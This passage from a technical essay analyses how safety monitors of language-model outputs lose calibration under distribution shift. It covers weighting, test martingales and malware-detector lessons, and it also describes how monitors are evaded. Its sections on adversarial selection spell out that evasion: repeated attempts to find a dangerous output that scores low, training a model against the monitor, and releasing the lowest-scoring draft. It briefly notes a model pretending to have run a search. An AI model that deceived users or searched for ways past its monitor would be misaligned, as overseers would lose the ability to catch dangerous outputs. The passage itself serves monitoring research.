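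But such forecasts can be badly wrong. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the real rate was 35.2. At that rate, 10,000 labelled outputs would contain 3.5 cases on average. Those cases would raise a team's estimate to only about 2 per 100,000 if the team had given the forecast the weight of a million labels, and to about 18 if it had given the forecast the weight of 10,000.

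## A monitor whose traffic changes after calibration

The validity proof pools a new output with the 1,000 calibration outputs and assumes that each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the new one. This assumption fails if the team calibrated on June's traffic and July's traffic has a different distribution, because outputs of the kinds that became more common are then more likely to be the new one.

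In June, a new output in a block of six, one of them dangerous, had a 1/6 chance of being the dangerous one. If dangerous outputs become ten times rarer in July, each of the five harmless outputs is about ten times as likely as the dangerous one to be the new output. The new output's chance of being dangerous falls to 0.1/5.1, or about 2%, but the monitor still reports 1/6.

### Inputs, base rates and the meaning of a score

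Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs that leaves each kind of output dangerous as often as before. It can happen when users start asking for different things. Because different kinds of output can share a score, the shift can change the probability that an output with a given score is dangerous. Suppose half of the outputs with a certain score come from long conversations, where 10% are dangerous, and half from short ones, where 1% are. The probability for that score is 5.5%. If the share from long conversations grows to 90%, the probability rises to 9.1%.

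In label shift, dangerous outputs become rarer or more common but otherwise look the same, so only the base rate changes. For example, a new version of the model might refuse nine in ten of the dangerous requests that the old one answered, whatever their topic. The scores remain as informative as before. If a high score was 100 times as common among dangerous outputs as among harmless ones, it still is.

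The meaning of a score changes when that ratio changes. A new model might write malicious code in a style absent from the scorer's training data, so that dangerous outputs get the scores that harmless ones used to get. For a predictor whose only input is the score, this is concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and labels. It is the hardest change to correct because the old labels contain no information about the new relation.

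### Longer prompts and the Gemini probes

Several monitors that Google DeepMind researchers tested failed when prompts were longer. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained activation probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. Except where the table notes otherwise, the training data contained no very long prompts. The long test prompts combined a request with large code repositories, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. These probes judge prompts, but a monitor of outputs could have the same problem.

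| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short harmless prompts | False alarms, long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% |
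| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

The linear probe averages its score over all the tokens in a prompt, so a short harmful request among a million tokens hardly affects it. The attention probe also takes an average, but gives some tokens more weight. The rolling-window probe takes the highest weighted average over any ten consecutive tokens, which a long harmless context can't dilute. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive. The last two rows show language models given only instructions to classify the prompt, and the smaller one missed more than half of the long attacks.

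A team would find it hard to notice such a failure from the alarms alone. On long prompts, the attention probe flagged far fewer attacks and no harmless prompts, so the team would see fewer alarms and might conclude that the traffic had become safer.

A Venn–Abers layer calibrated on short prompts wouldn't help. Most long attacks would score among the harmless prompts, where the intervals are narrow (such as 0 to 0.2% in the five-positive example) and would be wrong for these attacks.

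Other problems remained after the length problem was solved. The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, still missed 26% of the attacks that built up over several turns, even though the training data included such conversations. Safety tests can also differ from ordinary use in other ways. For example, Business Standard reported in August 2026 on 122 agent runs that the UK AI Security Institute conducted with internet access on and safety classifiers off.

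### Correcting for a new base rate

A pure change in the base rate has an exact correction. If the base rate was b during calibration and is now b′, each probability p becomes p′, where

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) × [b′/(1 − b′)] / [b/(1 − b)].

The ratio p/(1 − p) is the odds of danger, so the formula multiplies the old odds by the change in the odds for the whole stream. If the base rate in the five-positive example falls from 0.5% to 0.05% and nothing else changes, the multiplier is about 0.0995:

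| Position of the new output | Pair at a base rate of 0.5% | Pair at a base rate of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Above rank 1 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.13 to 1 |
| Just below rank 4 | 0.143 to 0.75 | 0.016 to 0.23 |
| Just below rank 20 | 0.024 to 0.091 | 0.0025 to 0.0099 |
| Just below rank 500 | 0 to 0.0022 | 0 to 0.00022 |

A team that skipped the correction would block or review far too much. Before the correction, an output just below rank 20 seemed clearly worth reviewing at the earlier break-even point of 0.5%, but the corrected interval leaves the decision open. The upper value above rank 1 stays at 1 because correcting for a new base rate doesn't change a probability of 1.

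The corrected pair keeps the Venn–Abers guarantee. The team would get the same pair by repeating both isotonic fits with each positive, including the trial one, counted as 0.0995 of an output. The blocks don't change, because the formula never reverses the order of two probabilities.

The difficulty is knowing the new base rate. The team can see what share of the traffic the monitor flags without labelling anything, but this share can't distinguish a safer stream from a worse monitor. Take a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%:

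| Situation | Base rate | Recall | Share flagged | Missed positives per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 0.5% | 80% | 1.40% | 10 |
| Base rate halves | 0.25% | 80% | 1.20% | 5 |
| Recall halves | 0.5% | 40% | 1.20% | 30 |

The share of outputs flagged falls to 1.20% whether the base rate or recall halves, but six times as many dangerous outputs get through when recall halves. If the team mistook a halving of recall for a halving of the base rate, it would lower its probabilities for low-scoring outputs even though those outputs had become more likely to be dangerous. The team can tell the two cases apart only by using labels from unflagged outputs.

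### Weighting the calibration set

When the mix of inputs changes, the standard repair is to reweight the calibration sample so that it resembles the new traffic. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight each calibration case by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times as common such a case is in the new traffic as in the old. If long conversations grow from 10% to 50% of traffic, each long one gets a weight of 5 and each short one a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56.

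Known weights restore the conformal guarantee by correcting the probabilities in the shuffling argument. An ordinary conformal set compares the new case with the calibration cases as if each case in the full collection were equally likely to be the new one. Given that collection, the correct probability for each case is its weight divided by the total weight. The weighted version uses these probabilities in the same comparison, and its coverage is again at least the chosen level.

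Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using 5,000 random splits and a target coverage of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 90.2% of test cases drawn from the same distribution, but only 82.2% after the researchers changed the mix of inputs. Using the exact weights raised coverage to 90.8%, although it varied more from split to split.

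Vovk and Petej proved validity only for the unweighted Venn–Abers predictor. A short literature search found no published proof for a weighted one, though one may exist. The earlier argument for weighted audits also applies here. If the calibration outputs are independent draws from June's traffic and the new output is an independent draw from July's, weighting the isotonic regression by the exact likelihood ratios keeps the value for the true label calibrated.

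This argument requires two things. First, any output that can occur in July must have been possible in June. If June's traffic contained no long conversations, no weight can make short ones represent them. Second, the team must know the weight for each trial label. If only the mix of inputs changes, the weight is the same for either label. If only the base rate changes, it depends only on the label. If the meaning of a score changes, the weights depend on the new relation between outputs and danger, which the team doesn't know.

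### When one positive carries the estimate

Weights use up data. A common rule of thumb, which Tibshirani and colleagues also use, gives the effective sample size as

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where the sums run over the weights of the calibration cases. This equals the actual number of cases if all the weights are equal and is smaller otherwise.

The loss can be severe for a monitor with five positives. Suppose long conversations make up half of July's traffic, and exactly one of June's five positives came from a long conversation. The result depends on how common long conversations were in June:

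| Long conversations in June | Effective number of labels | Effective number of positives | Weight on the one long positive | Estimated base rate for July | Estimate if that output had been harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 5.0 | 20% | 0.50% | 0.40% |
| 10% | 360 | 2.0 | 69% | 0.72% | 0.22% |
| 1% | 40 | 1.1 | 96% | 5.2% | 0.20% |

The last column shows how much the estimate for July depends on one label. When long conversations were 1% of June's traffic, that label changes the estimate by a factor of about 26. The team's view of how dangerous its traffic is would then depend on whether this output happened to be sampled and whether the reviewer labeled it correctly.

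The Venn–Abers intervals widen too, because the new output's trial label also carries that output's weight. If long conversations were 10% of June's traffic and were spread evenly over the ranking, a new output from a long conversation that scores just below rank 500 has an upper value of about 1.1%, compared with 0.22% without weights. This is above the 0.5% break-even point, so the decision is no longer settled. The wider interval correctly reflects the lack of evidence, but it means the team needs more reviews or more labels.

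Labelling new outputs is often the better remedy. In the case with 1% long conversations, the team has labelled only ten outputs from long conversations, too few to learn much about half of July's traffic with any method.

### Estimated weights

The team has to estimate the weights. It can train a classifier to tell June's outputs from July's and turn the classifier's probabilities into ratios. If the classifier trains on equal numbers from each month and gives an output an 80% chance of being from July, the weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Training requires no danger labels, so the team can use as many outputs as it likes.

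Weighting makes results less predictable, even when the weights are exact. Pournaderi and Xiang (2024), in *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, found that a weighted conformal method has very low or very high coverage on more calibration sets than an unweighted one. Their bound on the shortfall in coverage gets worse as the largest possible weight grows.

*Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (Pournaderi, 2026) proves that for n calibration cases the error scales with K/√n, where K² is the average squared weight in the old traffic. K is therefore a better measure of the damage than the largest weight. The effective sample size is n/K², so the two measures agree. In the lower two rows of the table above, the largest weights are 5 and 50, but K is only about 1.7 and 5.0. If K is infinite because a few rare cases have enormous weights, the error shrinks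 more slowly than 1/√n.

Pournaderi also finds that estimating the weights can lead to less random error than using the exact ones. For example, suppose long conversations were 10% of June's traffic but happen to make up 12% of the calibration set. With the exact weight of 5, they would count for too much. A weight fitted to the calibration set would be about 50/12, or 4.2, which brings them back to half of the total.

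The benefit depends on having the right model for the weights. A classifier that misses an important difference between June and July calibrates the monitor for traffic that doesn't exist, and more data won't remove that error. Pournaderi also warns that the usual bootstrap, which measures uncertainty by resampling the data, gives the wrong spread if it leaves the estimated weights fixed. These results are for conformal thresholds in large samples, so they don't show how well estimated weights would work with five positives.

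Weights may also address only a small part of the problem. Oancea (2026), in *Dynamic Regime-Aware Conformal Calibration for Reliable Economic Forecast Intervals under Multiple Distribution Shifts*, combined four kinds of weighting with a controller that adjusts the intervals after each observed error. On 48 economic and financial series, this method kept its coverage closest to the target, but removing its parts one at a time showed that the weighting contributed little to that result. The weights proposed for CORA, the phone-agent system described earlier, have the same purpose and would face the same limits.

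### A bound for drift of unknown form

A team that can't describe the change may still be able to limit its effect. Barber and colleagues developed a bound for this situation in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), using weights between 0 and 1 that the team fixes in advance. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives it in this form:

P(the set contains the true label) ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ.

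Here α is the chosen error level, and w̃ᵢ is the weight of calibration case i divided by one plus the sum of all the weights. The distance dᵢ measures how much swapping case i with the new case changes the distribution of the whole sequence. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the ordinary guarantee holds.

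The bound covers every kind of drift, but it is too coarse for rare events. Suppose again that the base rate falls from 0.5% to 0.05% and nothing else changes. Every dᵢ is then 0.45%, so a guarantee of 95% drops to about 94.55%. If the base rate instead doubled to 1%, the guarantee would drop to about 94.5%. That loss of half a percentage point is as large as the original base rate, so the set could miss every additional dangerous output without violating the bound.

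The same swapping argument gives a similar bound for the Venn–Abers pair. For any range of selected values, it limits how far the share of all outputs that are dangerous and fall in that range can be from the share those values predict. With equal weights, the difference is at most twice the average distance, or about 0.9 percentage points after the tenfold fall in the base rate. Only 0.05% of outputs are dangerous, so this bound excludes very little.

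The bound does suggest giving more weight to recent labels, since recent outputs probably resemble the new one more closely. This again reduces the effective number of positives. If the team found one positive in each of the last five months and halves the weight for each month of age, the two most recent positives have 77% of the positives' total weight, and the five are equivalent to about 2.8 equally weighted positives.

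### Detecting a change by betting

The team could instead test whether the traffic has changed. A team that repeats an ordinary significance test every day will eventually get a false alarm. A test martingale avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of fair bets.

The bettor starts with a stake of 1 and never borrows. For each new labelled case, a computer calculates a conformal p-value, roughly the share of cases so far that are at least as unusual as this one. Under exchangeability, these p-values are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The bettor can multiply the stake by any function of the p-value that averages 1 over this range, such as

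1.5 − p.

A surprising case with p = 0.1 multiplies the stake by 1.4, and an unsurprising one with p = 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. Under exchangeability, no betting strategy that relies only on past p-values can make the stake grow on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the team keeps betting. If the traffic has changed and unusual cases keep arriving, the stake can grow quickly.

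The 1% limit applies to false alarms, not to missed changes. A bettor who bets on the wrong kind of change may never win. Bets that use only the outputs can also reveal a new mix of inputs without showing whether the probabilities of danger are still right.

### How many labels reveal a fall in recall

Labels are the main constraint on checking a monitor of rare events. Suppose the team knows that recall was 80% and wants an alarm if it falls to 40%. It labels random outputs and bets each time it finds a positive. The stake triples if the monitor missed the positive and halves if the monitor flagged it. This bet is fair at a recall of 80%, because the expected multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.

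If recall has fallen to 40%, the stake reaches 100 after about 13 positives on average. At 5 positives per 1,000 outputs, finding that many positives takes about 2,700 labels on randomly chosen outputs, or 90 hours of work at two minutes a label. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, it takes about 133,000 labels.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the team knows the original recall. With four of the five calibration positives flagged, the interval for recall started at about 28%, so the team can't establish from the calibration set alone that recall was ever higher than 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the 5% level with a standard two-sample comparison, the team would need about 23 positives each from before and after the change, or about 4,600 random labels for each period.

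A large fall in the base rate shows up sooner, because each harmless label is weak evidence for it. A bettor who expects a fall from 0.5% to 0.05% multiplies the stake by 0.9995/0.995 for each harmless output, so the stake grows to 100 times its starting value after 1,021 consecutive harmless outputs. Each positive would cut the stake by nine tenths.

### WATCH

Some changes do no harm, so an alarm for every change would be a nuisance. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs two test martingales side by side. One tracks only the inputs, and when it detects a change, the system starts to estimate weights that correct for the new mix. The other uses the weighted p-values to bet on the prediction errors, and it raises an alarm only if the weights fail to account for the errors. An alarm with no detected change in inputs suggests that the relation between inputs and labels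 has changed.

In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of inputs after 500 cases without reducing the coverage of the prediction intervals. An ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one didn't. On images with increasing brightness distortion, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild changes but did raise one at the most severe level.

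They also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. The table gives averages over 200 runs, with false alarms limited to 1%:

| Dataset | WATCH | Ordinary martingale | Earlier test by Podkopaev and Ramdas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

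Betting was more than three times as fast as the earlier test, but weighting made no real difference. With a looser limit on false alarms, the advantage was less consistent. Although Prinster and colleagues describe their method, WATCH, as significantly faster, it then needed 156 cases on the bike-sharing data, while the fastest rival needed 154.

These delays are too short to expect from a monitor. Every case in the three datasets had a numerical outcome, so each one provided information about the prediction errors. A random sample of 116 outputs from the five-positive stream would contain only about 0.6 dangerous outputs on average. None of the experiments used language-model outputs or rare positives, and the system received the correct label for every case.

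In the first four versions of the WATCH paper, Prinster and colleagues claimed that the weighted p-values are independent whenever the weights are right. They later found a counterexample with three observations and added the condition that, given which values have occurred so far, the next case must not depend on their order. They say this condition holds for the change in inputs they test for, so their experiments are still valid.

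### Protecting the probabilities

A successful bet against a monitor's probabilities also shows how to improve them. If a bettor keeps winning by assuming that the probabilities are too low, the team should raise them. Vovk, Petej and Gammerman (2021), in *Protected probabilistic classification*, turn this idea into a method that keeps adjusting the output of a fixed classifier:

1. Choose a small family of corrections. The main experiments use nine, each of which multiplies the odds by a constant and raises them to a power.
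2. Give half of the initial weight to leaving the probabilities alone, and the other half to the corrections.
3. For each new case, report the weighted average of the original and corrected probabilities.
4. When the label arrives, multiply each option's weight by the probability it gave to that label.
5. Move a little weight between the corrections at every step, so that the method can follow a change that comes later.

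A correction that only multiplies the odds is the base-rate formula above, so the method can learn a new base rate from labels as they arrive.

The protection adds at most ln 2, or about 0.69, to the original classifier's total log loss. This bound holds for any sequence of cases, exchangeable or not. By comparison, a single positive that the monitor had given a probability of 0.5% adds 5.3 to the total.

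Vovk and colleagues tested the method on 45,211 marketing calls by a Portuguese bank, in chronological order. They trained classifiers on the first 10,000 calls, of which 3.5% led to a sale, compared with 14.0% of the remaining calls. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, protection cut the total log loss by 45% and raised the AUC from 0.692 to 0.898. On Australian electricity prices, it reduced the random forest's errors from 9,184 to 5,846.

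AUC rose because the method raised the probabilities when sales became more common, which improved comparisons between calls made at different times. Comparisons between calls made at the same time didn't improve, because none of the nine corrections reverses the order of two probabilities. Vovk and colleagues confirmed that much of the information was in the order of the labels. When they shuffled the descriptions of the calls so that the classifier had no useful information about them, protection still gave good results.

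In the main experiments, the method received the true label after every prediction, but a monitoring team would get far fewer labels. When the method received labels for only every 100th call, the improvement was smaller, and sales were still far more common than dangerous outputs usually are. If 0.5% of outputs were dangerous and a team randomly labelled one output in 100, it would find an average of one dangerous output for every 20,000 outputs produced.

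The team would also have to choose the corrections with rare events in mind. The constants in the bank experiment change the odds by a factor of at most 2.7 in either direction, but a tenfold fall in the base rate requires dividing them by about ten. The protected result is a single number without the Venn–Abers guarantee. The limit on its total loss holds under any drift, but that limit is relative to the original monitor's loss, so it is of little use if that monitor was already missing most of the dangerous outputs.

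## An attacker who chooses what the monitor sees

Drift usually happens for reasons unrelated to the monitor, such as new users or a new model version, and it can make dangerous outputs harder or easier to recognise. In adversarial selection, someone chooses cases that they want the monitor to get wrong, so the selection always works against the monitor. It can do this even when the overall mix of traffic barely changes.

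Suppose that in the five-positive example, 20% of dangerous outputs score below rank 50, among most of the harmless outputs. There is a 33% chance (0.8^5) that all five positives in the calibration set score higher, so the set may well contain none of these low-scoring dangerous outputs.

An attacker now makes ten independent attempts at a dangerous output and knows the score of each. Each attempt has a 20% chance of scoring in the bulk, so the attacker has a 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%, chance of finding at least one that does. If that output scores just below rank 500, the monitor reports an interval of 0 to 0.0022, even though the output is certainly dangerous.

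| Attempts | Chance of success if 1 dangerous output in 5 scores in the bulk | Chance of success if 1 in 100 does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% |
| 3 | 49% | 3% |
| 10 | 89% | 10% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 26% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% |

A better scorer lengthens the attacker's search for a dangerous output that scores low, but doesn't prevent it. Limiting the number of attempts also helps if the attempts go through the monitor. An attacker who stops at the first success or after ten tries would leave an average of 3.6 high-scoring dangerous outputs for reviewers to find. If the team suspends users after one such output, the attacker's chance of success falls to 20%. An attacker with a private copy of the scorer can search without reviewers seeing the failed attempts.

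### Why the interval stays narrow

The interval is correct for ordinary traffic. The bulk makes up 95% of the traffic and contains a fifth of the dangerous outputs, which is 0.1% of all outputs. About 0.1% of the outputs in the bulk are therefore dangerous, well inside the range from 0 to 0.22%.

The interval's width depends only on how many harmless calibration outputs score between rank 50 and the new output. The monitor looks up the probability pair in a table by score, so an attacker's output gets the same pair as a harmless output with the same score. A narrow interval means that the team has labelled many outputs in this part of the ranking, but it contains no information about how someone chose the new output.

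More labels don't help either. With 10,000 labels, the calibration set would contain about ten positives in the bulk, and the interval would narrow around 0.1%. That would improve the estimate for ordinary traffic, but the interval would be just as wrong for the attacker's output.

The validity proof fails here because the attacker submits only dangerous outputs with low scores, so the new output isn't exchangeable with the calibration set. Weighting the calibration set can't fix this if the set contains no dangerous outputs with low scores. A test martingale might detect many attacks if the team labelled enough of them, but a single attack would give it only one observation to bet on.

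### Training against the monitor

A developer can cause the same problem without any attacker by training a model to avoid outputs with high danger scores. This training discourages dangerous outputs that the monitor detects, but not those it misses.

Suppose a million outputs include 5,000 dangerous ones, of which 4,000 score high and 1,000 score in the bulk. If training removes only the high-scoring ones, the number of dangerous outputs falls by 80%, but the monitor's recall falls from 80% to zero because it misses all the dangerous outputs that remain. If the model instead learns to produce the same dangerous content in forms that score low, all 5,000 remain. The alerts stop in both cases, so the team can't use them to tell which has happened.

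Sampling several drafts and releasing the one with the lowest score has the same effect. If there are ten independent drafts and all are dangerous, the ten-attempt calculation applies again. A fresh calibration set from the trained model would restore exchangeability and reveal the new base rate, but the scorer might no longer separate dangerous outputs from harmless ones.

### Malware detection

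Malware authors have long adapted to detectors because they profit when their programs go unnoticed. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on 232,848 harmless and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. The researchers trained and calibrated the Drebin detector on the apps from 2014, then tested it on apps from each of the following 48 months. In less than a year, it was doing worse than random guessing.

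Their system, Transcendent, rejects predictions about unfamiliar apps and sets those apps aside for analysts:

1. Drebin classifies a new app as harmless or malicious.
2. Transcendent computes a conformal p-value, the share of calibration apps in the predicted class that are at least as unusual as the new one. With a classifier like Drebin, an app counts as unusual if it lies close to the boundary between the classes.
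3. If the p-value is below a threshold for that class, Transcendent rejects the prediction.

Barbero and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best results on the apps they kept while rejecting fewer than 15% of the calibration apps. They tested three ways of splitting the data between training and calibration. The table gives the average F1 score over the 48 months. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and is high only if both are high.

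| Calibration method | No rejection | Kept apps | Rejected apps | Kept apps, if Drebin's own probabilities decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One split | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Ten batches, pooled | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Ten folds, majority vote | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.06 | 0.53 |

Rejection helped a great deal with p-values but very little with the detector's own probabilities. Those probabilities worked much better on a collection of PDF files that changed much less over time. An old detector's confidence therefore seems less reliable when malware is changing quickly.

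The F1 scores of zero in the table mean that the detector would have missed all of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues interpret them as evidence that every rejected prediction was wrong, but F1 ignores harmless apps that the detector correctly calls harmless, and analysts may have received many of those too. Transcendent rejected about 26 apps a day on average, fewer than the 80 a day that an earlier study estimated an average company could label.

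Two older systems did worse on the same apps. CP-Reject, which relies on the ordinary conformal guarantee, couldn't separate good predictions from bad ones. DroidEvolver keeps retraining on its own predicted labels. This kept its mediocre performance stable for most of a two-year test, but in the last four months its wrong labels led to further errors. A team that let its monitor label the calibration data would run the same risk.

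The test was also harder than the one in the original Transcend study, which simulated change by combining two separate collections of apps. Barbero and colleagues compared the training and test malware using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The divergence was 697 in the original study and averaged 190 in theirs, so unfamiliar apps were easier to spot in the original test.

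According to *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026), Chow and colleagues used the Transcend data in 2023 to identify which malware families contributed most to the change. If a few families cause most of the decline, labelling new examples from those families would probably help more than labelling at random.

Rejection wouldn't stop the attacker in the ten-attempt example. An output just below rank 500 scores lower than about half of the harmless calibration outputs, so its p-value for the label "safe" is about 50%, and a test that uses only the score wouldn't reject it. The team would need a separate measure of unfamiliarity, based on the text or the model's activations, and an attacker who knew that measure could search for outputs that pass both tests. The malware authors in this study weren't trying to evade Transcendent,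 so the results don't show how well Transcendent would withstand such a search.

### Certified calibration

A team can prove a limit on the damage if the attacker can change each input only slightly. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, do this for image classifiers. Their certified calibration error is

max ECE(z(x₁ + γ₁), …, z(x_N + γ_N)), with every ‖γₙ‖ ≤ R.

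Here ECE is the expected calibration error, z is the classifier's confidence in its predicted label, and γₙ is the attacker's change to image n. This change is a vector of pixel values whose length can't exceed R. The certified error is the largest calibration error that any set of permitted changes can cause.

The method relies on earlier techniques that guarantee that each image's predicted label stays the same and its confidence stays between known limits. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with 90% confidence and 90 of them are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. If an attacker can move each confidence anywhere between 80% and 95%, they do the most damage by lowering it to 80% for the correct predictions and raising it to 95% for the wrong ones. The Brier score then rises from 0.09 to 0.126. If the two groups fall in different bins, the calibration error rises from zero to 27.5%.

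The Brier score has an exact worst-case formula. The worst-case calibration error is harder to compute because the attacker also decides which bin each prediction falls into. Emde and colleagues search for it with a numerical solver, which may not find it, so the value they report is only an approximate limit.

They also show that such attacks work in practice. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, small changes raised one classifier's calibration error from 3.7% to 47.2% without changing any predicted label, so a team that tracked only accuracy would not have noticed. An attacker could also use visible miscalibration to make the operator take the system offline.

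The table gives their certified results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images. Certified accuracy is the share of predictions that are correct and provably stay the same under any permitted change. The last column shows the better of two new methods that train the classifier on attacks against its calibration.

| Largest change R | Certified accuracy | Certified calibration error, standard adversarial training | Certified calibration error, new training |
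|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 41.3% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

Training helped mainly against larger changes, and on ImageNet it made only a 1% to 2% difference. Even the smallest certified error here is 20 times a base rate of 0.5%. The comparison only shows the scale, because the certified error measures confidence in the predicted label, not the probability of danger.

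This approach doesn't suit free text. Adding the word "not" can reverse an instruction's meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it, so numerical distance is a poor guide to whether two texts are equally dangerous. An attacker can also write something new instead of altering an existing text, as in the ten-attempt example, where each attempt is a fresh output and a limit on the size of changes doesn't apply. The technique also takes a lot of computation. Emde and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image to obtain the guarantees in one experiment, which would be impractical for a guard model reading long outputs.

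### Selection by a known rule

Conformal methods can handle deliberate selection if the team knows the selection rule. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) develops such a method for protein engineers, who train a model on measured proteins and then use it to design new ones with better predicted properties. The designs depend on the training data, so they aren't exchangeable with it.

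The method weights each measured protein by how much more likely the design process was to produce it than the original sampling was. The design process depends on the measurements, so the method recomputes it for each protein as if that protein had been the new one. For any model, the resulting set contains the new protein's true value with at least the chosen probability. With separate data for training and calibration, the method reduces to the ordinary weighting described in the previous section.

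The theorem requires that the relation between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same, and that the original sampling could have produced every possible design. The engineers also need to know the design distribution, which is realistic because they choose it. In their experiments, Fannjiang and colleagues sampled designs with probability proportional to exp(λ × predicted value) and set λ in advance.

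A developer who always releases the lowest-scoring of ten drafts also knows the selection rule. If the drafts are independent draws from ordinary traffic, this selection makes an output 10u⁹ times as common, where u is the share of outputs that score higher. With these weights, the Venn–Abers interval just below rank 500 runs from 0 to about 2%, nine times as wide as before. The five positives score so high that their combined weight is less than one billionth, so the interval depends almost entirely on harmless outputs. These weights are wrong if the ten drafts all answer one dangerous request, because the drafts are then not draws from ordinary traffic.

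The team's own choices create a selection problem even without an attacker. Jin and Candès (2022), in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, show this with a collection of molecules, 3% of which were active against an HIV target. They selected every molecule whose conformal set contained only the label "active". The sets had the promised 90% coverage, but about 80% of the selected molecules were inactive. Even with 99% coverage, more than 35% of those selected were inactive. Coverage is an average over all molecules, and the errors were concentrated among the few selected.

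Their remedy limits the expected share of false selections. Applied to a monitor with n calibration outputs and m new ones, it works as follows:

1. For each new output, count the harmless calibration outputs that score higher, add one, and divide by n + 1. This is its p-value.
2. Choose a limit q for the share of selected outputs that are harmless.
3. Find the largest number k for which at least k new outputs have a p-value of at most qk/m.
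4. Select the new outputs that meet this condition.

Jin and Candès prove that the expected share of harmless outputs among those selected is then at most q, provided the calibration outputs and the new ones satisfy an exchangeability condition. This guarantee is useful for a review queue but hard to use with few labels. With 1,000 calibration outputs, no p-value can be below 1/1,001, so with q set to 10%, the method selects either nothing or at least about 1% of the new outputs. Only about 0.5% of the outputs in a large batch from this stream are dangerous, so roughly half or more of any selection would be harmless. Such selections must be rare to keep the expected harmless share within 10%, so the method would usually select nothing, even with a perfect scorer.

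*Confidence on the Focal* (2024) constructs prediction sets that have the promised coverage among selected cases, again for stated selection rules. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a similar result by comparing the new case only with the calibration cases that the same rule would have selected. In the ten-attempt example, those would be the dangerous outputs with low scores. The team doesn't know which outputs the attacker would choose, and its calibration set contains no dangerous outputs in the bulk.

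### Calibration against any sequence of outcomes

Another line of research drops exchangeability altogether. It treats forecasting as a repeated game in which a forecaster states a probability and an opponent decides the outcome. After each round, the forecaster learns what happened. The total calibration error after T rounds is

Σ_p |Σ (yₜ − p)|,

where the inner sum covers the rounds in which the forecast was p, and yₜ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. The forecaster is calibrated in the long run if this error grows more slowly than T, so that the average error per round approaches zero.

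No fixed procedure can achieve this against an opponent who sees the forecast first. The opponent makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. Forecasts below 50% are then always too low and the rest always too high, so the average error stays at about 50% or more.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomising. The opponent may know the method and all past forecasts, but must choose the outcome without seeing the current forecast.

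A later, simpler version of the argument uses a grid of forecasts, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. The forecaster keeps a running total of yₜ − p for each forecast p. The total for 0% can never be negative and the total for 100% can never be positive, so if no total is zero, some forecast with a positive total must be directly below one with a negative total on the grid. The forecaster picks randomly between these two.

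Suppose the total is 2 for forecasts of 30% and −1 for forecasts of 40%. The forecaster chooses 30% with probability one third and 40% with probability two thirds. If the event occurs, a forecast of 30% makes its total worse, while a forecast of 40% improves its total. If the event doesn't occur, the reverse is true. On average, the two effects almost cancel whichever outcome the opponent chooses.

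### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2005), in *Defensive Forecasting*, achieve a weaker form of calibration without randomising. They add a third player, the Skeptic, who bets against the forecasts as in the test martingales of the previous section. In each round, the Skeptic announces a betting rule S(p) that depends continuously on the forecast p. The forecaster then chooses p, the opponent reveals the outcome y, and the Skeptic gains

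S(p)(y − p).

Their theorem states that the forecaster can always prevent the Skeptic's capital from growing, whatever the outcomes are. The proof takes three cases:

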